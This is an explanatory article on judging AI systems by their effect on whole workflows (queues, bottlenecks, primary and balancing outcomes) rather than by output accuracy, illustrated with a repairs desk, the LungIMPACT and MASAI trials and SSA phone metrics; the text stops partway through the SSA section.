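# Evaluating AI by Its Effect on the Workflow Rather Than by Its Individual Outputs

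## What it means to judge AI by its effect on the workflow

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure a system's output-level accuracy by comparing its answers, one by one, with a reference they trust, such as a specialist's diagnosis or a set of software tests. Workflow evaluation measures workflow outcomes, the results of the whole process once people use the system in it, such as how long patients wait for treatment, how large the backlog is at the end of the week, or how many staff hours it takes to resolve a case. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, because an answer is only one step in a pathway, the full sequence of steps from a case's arrival to its final result.

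For example, tenants of a housing association might write to its repairs desk about dripping taps, broken boilers and, occasionally, a smell of gas. A clerk reads each message, decides who to send and books the visit. The association then buys a model that scores each message for danger and flags those above a threshold, so that the clerk can deal with them first.

### Measures of output

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages describe a real danger. The model flags 45 of them and 57 of the 950 harmless ones. The standard measures are calculated from these counts.

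| Measure | Meaning | Repairs desk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all messages that the model classifies correctly | 938 of 1,000 (93.8%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous messages that it flags | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Specificity | Share of harmless messages that it leaves alone | 893 of 950 (94%) |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless messages that it flags | 57 of 950 (6%) |

Accuracy is the weakest of the four measures when the dangerous case is rare. A model that never flagged anything would score 95% here, higher than the useful model.

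All four figures change with the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high while the decisions are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but relying on the model would then steer even women at extremely high risk away from the advanced surgery they need.

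Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harm. For that tumour model, clinicians often recommend 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value is enough to show that a model is useful, and that statistical performance is essential but not sufficient for deciding whether to use it. They recommend adding a measure such as net benefit, which weighs the harm of false alarms against the benefit of correct ones. This is an improvement, but it still scores each decision separately and doesn't account for the time people spend waiting.

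*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of models that predict which adults in an emergency department will deteriorate or need critical care, and found an AUC of 0.874. Its exploratory projection for 10,000 visits was 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false-positive escalations. Whether a department should want that trade depends partly on how busy the staff handling the escalations would be, which the AUC doesn't measure.

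The usual measure for systems that write text or code is a task success rate. One such measure, pass@k, is the share of programming problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports a pass@k of 89% and tickets closed 32% faster, and by the usual reasoning the company would deploy the assistant. Neither number measures the effect on the security engineers or on the customers who end up with the software. The paper also collects 28 deployment cases, from fields such as education, healthcare and law, in which systems scored well but were not correspondingly useful. These cases show that the gap occurs in many settings, but not how often it occurs.

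### Workflow outcomes

At the repairs desk, the workflow outcomes would include the hours from a tenant's message to safe wiring, the number of open repairs at the end of the week, the staff time per finished repair, and the share of tenants who have to write again. The model's sensitivity is not one of them. If the electrician has no free slot before Thursday, the repair happens on Thursday whether the model flags the message at nine on Monday or the clerk finds it unaided at noon.

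Researchers measure workflow outcomes much less often than accuracy, at least in health care, where most of the controlled evidence comes from. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) found workflow or process measures in 13 of the 275 records it reviewed (4.7%). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Among the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes, the primary measure was accuracy in 39 and time or efficiency in nine. Studies of screening and triage tools, which are meant to save time, looked at the speed of the pathway more often.

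The methods for studying whole processes are much older than AI systems. Agner Krarup Erlang founded queueing theory in the early twentieth century while working out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed. It became a standard tool of operations research, the mathematical planning of services and production. Banks, airlines, police forces and ambulance services adopted it, according to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*; hospitals used it less. Other methods came from medicine. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, and medical researchers developed the randomised trial to find out whether a treatment helps patients.

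### Why waits are not proportional to load

A queue forms whenever work temporarily arrives faster than people can handle it. In queueing theory, a customer is whoever or whatever waits, and a server is whoever or whatever the customer waits for. Green's examples include X-ray images waiting for a radiologist and patients waiting for a hospital bed. The arrival rate is the number of cases that come in per hour. Service time is the time a worker spends on one case, not counting the wait before it. Capacity is the number of cases the workers could finish per hour if they were never idle, and utilisation is the share of that capacity that arriving work takes up.

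Utilisation has to stay below 100%. Green gives the example of an emergency room where ten patients arrive per hour and each clinician can treat two. The room needs six clinicians, because five could never make up the time they spend idle during quiet spells, and the queue would keep growing.

In a pathway with several steps, the bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity sets the pathway's pace. That capacity is often smaller than a staff list suggests. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models AI-assisted work as a queue for human attention and interprets capacity as that of the scarce reviewers, such as senior engineers or expert adjudicators, because AI-assisted work places the most load on them.

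How long cases wait depends on utilisation in a way that surprises most people. The simplest model has one worker, cases that arrive at random and independently of each other, and exponential service times, meaning that most cases are short and a few are very long. Write S for the mean service time, u for utilisation and W for the mean wait before service starts. A new case finds on average L cases ahead of it, counting the one in progress, and each needs S on average, so W = L × S. (This holds even for the half-finished case, because with exponential service times the time already spent on a case gives no clue to the time remaining.) L in turn equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends in the system, which is W + S. Since the arrival rate times S is u, the two relations combine into W = u × (W + S), and therefore

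W = S × u / (1 − u).

If the clerk at the repairs desk needs six minutes per message, capacity is ten messages an hour, and the waits are these:

| Messages per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes |

From the first row to the last, the load less than doubles, while the wait grows nineteenfold. Green describes an "elbow" in the curve, beyond which small increases in utilisation cause large increases in delay. More variable arrivals or service times move the elbow to a lower utilisation, and a larger pool of workers moves it to a higher one. Two clerks who share one queue, each at 90% utilisation, would keep messages waiting for 26 minutes on average instead of 54. The formula also assumes that the arrival rate stays constant long enough for the wait to settle into an average, which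 does not happen at a repairs desk on a Monday morning. It is therefore more useful for showing how delay grows with utilisation than for forecasting actual waits.

Because of this shape, the value of a time saving from AI depends on how busy the desk is. Suppose the model shortens the clerk's work by 10%, from 6 minutes per message to 5.4. At nine messages an hour, the mean wait falls from 54 minutes to 23. At five messages an hour, it falls from 6 minutes to 4.4, a difference tenants would not notice. If the manager of the busy desk then uses the saving to send the clerk ten messages an hour, utilisation returns to 90% and the wait rises to 49 minutes. If checking the model's flags instead adds 18 seconds to the original 6 minutes, the wait at nine messages an hour doubles to 108 minutes. The model's accuracy on individual outputs could be the same in all these cases.

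*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, a 2025 modelling study, examined a tool at one hospital site that moves scans with a suspected blood clot in the lung to the front of the reading queue. The time saved depended on the tool's diagnostic performance, but also on the interval between scans, the number of radiologists, their reading time and the share of patients who had a clot.

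### Four ways accuracy fails to carry through

An accurate system can leave the workflow as it was, or make it worse, for four main reasons.

- The delay lies at another step. In an English emergency urology clinic, 64% of the pathway's duration came after the doctor's assessment, according to *Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic*, and in the LungIMPACT trial of Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, X-ray reports arrived after 34 hours instead of 47 while the median time to a CT scan stayed at 53 days.
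- AI prioritisation, the use of a model's output to move some cases ahead of others, only reorders the queue, so that time saved for some patients is a delay for others, a trade-off that *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) traces to the clinical setting as well as to the accuracy of the tools.
- Review and rework consume the saving: Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its drafts and later repairing the errors that slipped through take less human time than doing the work by hand.
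- People do not act on the output, or act too late. In a hospital study of alerts for impending cardiac arrest, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, lower compliance and longer delays went together with poorer outcomes, though the study was not randomised and other differences between patients or wards may explain part of this.

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, counted 40 positive results among 54 randomised trials. They judged results mainly by each trial's own primary endpoint, and for systems that interpret images the consistent benefit was in diagnostic accuracy, so the count gives little information about effects on queues. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support gave mixed results, which the reviewers link to how well each tool fitted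 into the workflow.

### What output tests remain good for

Output tests are quick to run and easy to repeat. The housing association can keep a file of old messages with known answers and run every new version of the model on it in an afternoon. A workflow study takes months, and the system may change in the meantime. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI changes human performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues consider benchmarks alone a poor guide to real-world effects, but the experts reported that models change mid-study, which makes it unclear what the study measured. Evaluators who rerun a fixed test set can at least see that the model has changed.

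The stronger reason to test individual outputs is that workflow averages can hide rare, dangerous errors. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages report a dangerous problem, and an update lowers the repair model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Five more dangerous messages then go unflagged. If each waits three days longer, the average wait over all 1,000 messages rises by about 22 minutes, far too little to stand out from ordinary weekly variation. The average over the 50 dangerous messages rises by about seven hours, but even that is hard to detect with so few cases, because repair times may easily vary by days. Testing the update on 500 archived dangerous messages would show misses rising from about 50 to about 100, without delaying anyone's repair.

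LungIMPACT's comparison of waiting times found no benefit for patients, but the researchers also had experts examine 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed. The experts recommended referral for suspected lung cancer in 672 of them. The radiologist or the tool had missed some of those findings, and average times to CT would not have identified any of them.

Output tests also help managers find the cause of a disappointing workflow outcome. A manager can use a recent test on local cases to decide whether to look at the model or at the steps around it.

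## Mapping the workflow and finding where the time goes

A manager who knows how long each step of a workflow takes now can work out, before buying a model, the most it could speed up the whole process. At the repairs desk, she first decides where the workflow starts and ends, for example when a tenant's message arrives and when the wiring is safe. She then follows some recent cases and writes down every step, including the phone calls and handovers that the official procedure leaves out.

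For each step she notes when the case was ready for it, when someone began work and when they finished, which separates waiting time from working time. Computer systems often log only the finish, so staff may have to write down the other times by hand for a week or two. She also notes the step's capacity and its owner, meaning the person or team who has to act before the case can move on. For faulty wiring, the map might look like this:

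| Step | Owner | Capacity | Waiting | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message and choose a trade | Clerk | 10 an hour | 54 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Agree a time with the tenant | Booking team | 6 an hour | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Make the wiring safe | Electrician | 6 a day | 66 hours | 1 hour |

The tenant waits about 72 hours in all, and people work on the case for 76 minutes of them.

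Some services have a ready-made map. NHS England's *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* sets one out for suspected lung cancer in England's National Health Service. Staff should report a chest X-ray within 24 hours and, if it looks suspicious, carry out a CT scan (a more detailed, cross-sectional X-ray) the same day or within 72 hours. A specialist clinic follows on day 6 and a meeting of specialists on day 21, and the patient should have an answer by day 28. An audit table lists the steps, with columns for whether the service exists and has enough capacity. The national pathway behind this map aims for treatment by day 49, according to Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation's *The Need for Speed*.

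These are targets, but a workflow map needs measured times. Woznitza and colleagues note in their paper on the LungIMPACT trial that in April 2025 the median wait was two days for the report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor (GP) and 15 days for a chest CT.

The owner column can expose problems that timestamps would not. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff in Glasgow before their hospitals introduced software that flags suspicious chest X-rays so that patients can return quickly for a CT. Somebody would have to phone those patients, and one radiologist thought it inappropriate for administrative staff to do so. An administrator didn't want to make the call, and expected that GPs would not have warned the patients.

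### The zero-time test

The manager can then use the map to calculate how much the total time would fall if the AI-assisted step took no time. If that step takes t, including its waiting time, and the whole pathway takes T, the largest possible saving is t/T of the total time. A system that removes a fraction f of the step's time saves f × t/T. At the repairs desk, t is one hour and T is 72 hours, so even a perfect, instantaneous model would shorten the pathway by only 1.4%. Computer engineers use the same reasoning in Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

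The actual saving may be smaller. When two steps run side by side, shortening the quicker one does not shorten the workflow. A case that leaves one step early may also wait longer at the next, as the flagged message does when the electrician has no free slot before Thursday.

It may also be larger if, for example, the clerk who no longer reads messages helps the booking team. The test assumes that everything outside the AI-assisted step stays the same. An X-ray trial described below shows how misleading the test can be when that assumption is wrong.

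### Faster reports in LungIMPACT

In much of the NHS, patients sent by their GP for a chest X-ray go home afterwards, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reports on the X-ray later. LungIMPACT tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the reporting list would lead to earlier CT scans and lung cancer diagnoses. The researchers randomised whole days at each of five NHS trusts (hospital organisations), so that well-staffed and badly staffed days would be spread across both arms.

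Qure.ai's qXR program analysed every X-ray. On "on" days, it also sent an alert to the worklist for each image it classed as suspicious, so that staff could report it first. On "off" days, it sent no alerts, but staff still saw its markings when they opened an image. The trial therefore measured the effect of prioritisation alone, not the effect of introducing AI to a hospital that had none.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), describes a plan for eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays. It also tells patients that on days when the AI is on, they may have to wait while staff check the result, and may have a CT the same day if possible. The trial did not require hospitals to arrange same-day CTs, and staff could review an X-ray immediately in either arm.

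Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024 and followed the patients until June 2025. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of them. The table gives median times from the X-ray. The ratios compare averages taken on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very long waits. A ratio below 1 means the "on" days were faster.

| Time from X-ray to | Off | On | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
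|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Any later CT | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT that the X-ray report called for | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

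Only the report came clearly sooner. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ between the arms either.

One could have predicted this from the zero-time test. The 13 hours saved are about 1% of 53 days, and even an instant report would have saved only 47 hours, or less than 4%. But 53 days is a poor measure of the pathway, because it includes many CTs unrelated to the X-ray, such as those after a later emergency visit. When the report called for the CT, the median was seven days on "off" days. The 47-hour reporting time is more than a quarter of that, and the 13 hours saved are about 8%. An instant report would cut the 46 days to diagnosis by about two days, or 4%, and the actual improvement would cut them by about half a day.

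These percentages are rough because the medians of the steps do not add up to the median of the whole. Suppose three patients wait one, two and nine days for a report, and then nine, two and one days for a CT. The median wait for each step is two days, but the total waits are ten, four and ten days, so the median total is ten. Means do add up. In this example, the mean wait is four days for each step and eight days in total. A manager with her own records should therefore use means, or calculate each case's shares separately. LungIMPACT's medians also describe different groups of patients. The 47 hours cover nearly all "off"-day patients, most of whom never had a CT.

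The trial rules out a benefit more firmly for time to CT, where the interval allows a reduction of at most 7%, than for time to diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect on diagnosis conclusive too, but that interval runs from about eight days sooner to seven days later, and they had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten days. The interval doesn't exclude a gain of a week, but a head start of only half a day makes one implausible.

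There is weak evidence the other way: 3.4% of patients had a CT within two weeks on "on" days, compared with 3.0% on "off" days. This difference may be due to chance, but comparing waiting times only among the people scanned would not detect it.

Most of the delay came after the report. Across both arms of the trial, patients had 172 CTs on the day of the X-ray and 477 within 72 hours, split almost equally between "on" and "off" days. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, compares these numbers with more than 93,000 X-rays, most of which gave no reason for a CT. It is fairer to compare them with the 2,766 CTs done within two weeks, of which 17% met the 72-hour standard. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said in UCLH's statement, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He meant telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic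 appointment and the specialists' meeting.

The researchers therefore argue for redesigning the pathway so that a person reviews each flagged X-ray at once and, if they agree with the software, starts a set of further tests and referrals before the patient leaves. According to UCLH, this would require investment in staff and infrastructure as well as in AI. LungIMPACT did not test such a redesign. Its researchers chose not to require immediate review during "on" days because they would then have been testing a new pathway as well as the software.

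A map that shows only the intended route would leave out some of the patients who waited longest. For 86 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the radiology report recorded nothing abnormal. The software had flagged something on the X-rays of 53 of them, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for people whose X-rays were both reported as abnormal and flagged by the software. Prioritising their X-rays could only have got these 53 people a normal report sooner. The comparison was not part of the original plan, and the software may have flagged something other than the cancer, so nobody knows how many of the 53 could have been diagnosed earlier.

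Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported better interim results, which Woznitza presented at a radiology congress in late 2024. Median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference, and urgent referrals came after 10 days instead of 14. Time to diagnosis did not differ significantly among the 191 cancers found by then. The CT advantage had disappeared by the final analysis, which covered 13,347 scans rather than 2,750. Both interim medians for time to CT were far below the final 53 days, probably because many of the later scans had not yet taken place.

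In June 2026, less than three months after the full results, the British government promised £20 million to bring AI tools for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) cites early data that radiologists using the tools analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". This compares an average with the hardest cases, and it covers only one step. Even a true saving of four days would be about 6% of the 62 days within which treatment should start. LungIMPACT gives reason to doubt the department's expectation that faster analysis will help more patients start treatment on time. It does not contradict the policy itself, since the government is paying for a second check on X-rays and the trial had AI in both arms.

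### Immediate reports and same-day scans

An earlier trial had given the researchers good reason to hope for more. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, compared immediate and standard reporting of GP-requested chest X-rays, both without AI, at Homerton University Hospital in London. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 with standard reporting.

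The protocol, Woznitza, Devaraj and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of chest X-rays from general practice*, describes what differed. The researchers randomised half-day sessions. In immediate sessions a trained radiographer reported the X-ray while the patient was still in the department, and offered a CT on the spot if it looked suspicious. In standard sessions a radiographer reported it by the next working day, and the department's secretaries then offered the patient a CT appointment. (If the radiographer who took the X-ray was worried by it, the patient got an immediate report in either kind of session.)

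Standard reports at Homerton were already fast, so the median reporting time fell only from one hour to zero. Under the zero-time test, the predicted saving would have been one hour in 63 days, less than a tenth of 1%. This was an underestimate because the next step also changed. The patient was still in the building and could walk to the scanner, which removed the booking, the wait for a slot and the second journey.

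| | Homerton trial (radioX) | LungIMPACT |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One London hospital, 2017–18 | Five English trusts, 2023–24 |
| X-rays | 8,682 | 93,326 |
| Lung cancers | 49 | 558 |
| What changed | Report and offer of a CT before the patient left | Suspicious X-rays moved up the reporting list |
| Median time to report | 1 hour to 0 | 47 hours to 34 |
| Median time to diagnosis | 63 days to 32 | 46 days to 44 |

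The trials had comparable patients and measured time to diagnosis in comparable ways, but they tested different things. Homerton's standard reports were also far quicker than LungIMPACT's prioritised ones, so reporting speed can't explain the contrast in results. The most likely explanation is the same-day scan, and the contrast doesn't show that radiographers do better than software.

That explanation probably doesn't account for the whole effect, though. A same-day scan saves the wait for a CT appointment, which was probably one or two weeks, judging from LungIMPACT's seven days and the national median of 15. That is at most half of the 31 days. Some of the rest may have come from patients reaching the clinic with their scans already done, and some is probably chance, because one arm had only 27 cancers and the other 22. A quarter of patients had a diagnosis within 19 days instead of 29,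 and three quarters had one within 70 days instead of 78. Those gaps of ten and eight days are close to the 11 days the researchers had expected.

Other results from Homerton are mixed. The median time to diagnosis was also 63 days at a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting, which suggests that the standard arm was not unusually slow, though that figure rests on 11 cancers. But among patients whom GPs referred urgently, those without lung cancer left the cancer pathway no sooner with immediate reporting (30 days against 27), although an early CT should have helped them too.

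Neither trial combined AI flags with a faster route to a CT scan. The hospitals in Glasgow did, using the same software as LungIMPACT. In interviews at least five months later, staff told Steel and colleagues that patients who qualified were getting a CT within a few days, and the two focus group patients with lung cancer said the same. A radiographer estimated that about one in ten patients phoned the office in a panic to ask why the hospital was calling them back. These are impressions from 14 staff and a few patients. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that 87,000 X-rays were evaluated and lists four papers as still being written.

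Even a large measured effect in Glasgow would be the combined effect of the software and the new route. Woznitza and colleagues describe the same problem in two before-and-after evaluations. At one trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI, but the trust had also redesigned the pathway extensively. A Scottish service cut the mean time to treatment from 58 days to 51, but it had meanwhile added a radiologist, administrative support and a pathway navigator, who guides patients through the steps. A manager who keeps a dated list of such changes alongside the map can at least avoid crediting all of the improvement to the software.

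### Tests in the urology clinic

*Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic* describes a clinic that was considering AI-supported triage. Evaluators first timed 80 visits over two weeks without any AI. The average visit took 2 hours 42 minutes, and 64% of that came after the doctor's assessment. Registration, triage by a nurse, and the waits for the nurse and the doctor took up the other 58 minutes or so, and faster triage could save only part of that. Triage also stopped whenever the only triage nurse was busy with catheters or dressings, and a model that sorts patients faster would not free the nurse from that work.

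Tests such as ultrasound scans and blood tests accounted for much of the later delay. Patients who had tests spent 2 hours 20 minutes between seeing the doctor and leaving, compared with 1 hour 2 minutes for those who did not. The tests may not explain the whole difference, because patients who need them probably have more serious problems and the evaluators knew whether tests took place in only 51 of the 80 visits. Asking a senior doctor for advice did not lengthen visits significantly.

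The evaluators suggest using triage to identify patients who will need tests, so that a nurse can start the tests while the patients wait for the doctor. This could save at most the time patients now spend waiting for the doctor, and some patients might have tests that the doctor would not have ordered. The evaluators recorded when doctors ordered tests, but not when each test began or when its result came back. The delay could therefore be in the queue for the ultrasound machine, in the laboratory, or between the result coming back and a doctor reading it. Ordering tests earlier would do little to shorten the last of these.

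## Choosing what to measure

Before the AI system is in use, the manager has to decide which results will count as success. The possible measures range from the system's individual answers to what happens to the people the service is for.

| Level | Repairs desk | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Share of dangerous messages that the model flags | Share of cancers that the software marks on the image |
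| Step | Clerk's minutes per message | Radiologists' readings per woman |
| Pathway | Hours from message to safe wiring | Days from mammogram to diagnosis |
| Final result | Tenants injured by faulty wiring | Deaths from breast cancer |

The higher levels matter more but are harder to measure. Injuries from wiring are so rare that one housing association might wait decades for enough of them to compare, and they depend on much besides the repairs desk. The lower levels can be measured quickly, but improvements there may not lead to improvements at higher levels. In LungIMPACT, for example, faster reports did not lead to earlier CT scans. A good choice is usually the highest level that the system could plausibly change and that the evaluators have enough cases and time to measure. At the repairs desk, the pathway is the highest level that meets both conditions.

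### One primary outcome

Evaluators choose one measure, the primary outcome, to decide whether the system worked, and they write it down before they see any results. With many measures, one will probably improve by luck. If a manager compares 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A primary outcome needs an exact start, an exact stop and a rule for which cases count. The manager of the repairs desk might choose the number of hours from a message's arrival until the electrician records that the wiring is safe, for every message that describes a dangerous electrical fault. She has several decisions to make here:

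- If the clock started when the clerk opened the message, the time it lay unread would not count.
- If it stopped when the team booked a visit, quick bookings for distant dates would look like progress.
- Somebody has to judge which messages describe danger without seeing the model's flags. Otherwise an update that stopped flagging the difficult cases could appear to speed up repairs.
- A fault that a tenant reports at 5 p.m. on Friday and the electrician repairs at 10 a.m. on Monday took 65 hours by the calendar, but only one hour if the desk counts working time from 9 to 5. The tenant lives with the fault for all 65.
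- Repairs still open at the end of the study have to stay in the analysis, or the slowest cases disappear from it.

### Typical waits and long waits

The mean, the median and a high percentile describe different aspects of the same waits. Suppose that before the association introduces the model, ten tenants wait 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 36 and 48 hours, and that afterwards ten others wait 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 60 and 120 hours.

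| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Median | 29 hours | 17 hours |
| 90th percentile (nine in ten wait no longer than this) | 36 hours | 60 hours |

The mean wait has not changed, but the median shows that the typical tenant gets help much sooner, and the 90th percentile shows that the unluckiest wait far longer. AI prioritisation can easily produce this pattern. High percentiles need plenty of data, though. With 40 cases, the 95th percentile depends on the two or three slowest.

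The mean is still needed to calculate workload, because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) examined 438,484 readings of screening mammograms in Norway. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. Multiplying the number of readings by the median gives about 3,000 hours of work, but the true total was about 5,000. The mean is also more sensitive than the median to bad records. The researchers removed readings longer than ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had taken a break or forgotten to log out. This lowered the mean from 48 seconds to 41 but left the median at 25.

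### Balancing measures

A balancing measure detects harm or delay that an improvement has moved elsewhere. For the repairs desk, the manager could track these:

| Balancing measure | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| 90th-percentile wait for unflagged repairs | Flagged cases jump ahead at other tenants' expense |
| Share of tenants who report the same fault again within 30 days | Staff close cases without fixing the fault |
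| Share of callers who hang up before getting help | The average wait falls because people give up |
| Overtime in every team on the map | The clerk's saved work has moved to the booking team or electricians |
| Dangerous messages found in a random sample of unflagged ones | Staff rely on the model and miss what it misses |

She also has to decide in advance how much worse each one may get. Otherwise, she may be tempted to explain away a bad result once the main measure has improved.

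### Workload and safety in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial measured both workload and a safety outcome, and set a limit of this kind. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

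The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancer results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the raw counts.

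| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. This reduction would not be worthwhile if they missed more cancers, so the researchers had decided that the interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher with AI. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its safety condition because the upper end is below 1.20. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference and an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the 12% fall as nonsignificant.

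The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers (338 out of 420 with AI). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If these differences are not just chance, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have been found later, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Confirming this would take results from later screening rounds and eventually a comparison of deaths.

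### From minutes saved to capacity

MASAI counted readings, which are short tasks. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for each, somewhat more than they measured, and treat 1,260 hours as a radiologist's working year. On those assumptions, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI would save about 807 hours, or roughly two thirds of one radiologist's year. The 83 additional recalls, at an hour each, would offset about a tenth of that saving. This estimate is rough because the mammograms that still go to two radiologists may take longer than average to read.

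Norway's 16 breast centres have 70.7 radiologist posts between them, and reading screening mammograms takes up 6.5 of these. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram, it would free 3.3 posts, or less than 5% of the total. But if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would require 4.6 more posts. The saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. In the MASAI trial, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, and a similar rise in Norway would leave most of the saving intact.

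A saving of 3.3 posts across 16 centres is about one day a week at each. A centre can use that day for other work, such as a clinic for women with symptoms, if it gathers the saved minutes into one block. If the minutes stay scattered through the week, they may only make the radiologists' days less rushed, which is worth having but doesn't shorten any queue. In an announcement of MASAI's full results, quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said that letting radiologists focus on other tasks "might shorten the waiting times for patients". To find out, a hospital would have to measure those waits and record what the radiologists did with the saved time.

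At the repairs desk, a model that saves the clerk 36 seconds on each of 56 messages a day frees about 34 minutes. That time helps the booking team only if the manager trains the clerk to make bookings and puts the work on the rota. The manager should therefore measure staffing outcomes, such as paid hours by team, overtime, finished repairs per paid hour, and the tasks that fill the freed time. Multiplying the time saved per message by the number of messages gives only the maximum possible gain.

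### Answered calls at US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 74 million people. Its national phone line has an AI agent that answers 74 frequently asked questions in conversation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's independent auditor, described the line in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). In the fiscal year ending September 2025, AI and other automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency's main measure, the average speed of answer, fell from 27.9 minutes to 15.9.

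Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the audit after her staff found much longer waits. The difference came mainly from callbacks. When the estimated wait exceeds five minutes, callers can hang up and keep their place in the queue until the agency calls back. The agency records a wait of zero minutes for everyone who accepts this offer immediately. The table combines the auditor's numbers with the average time on hold from Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The last row is calculated from the other two.

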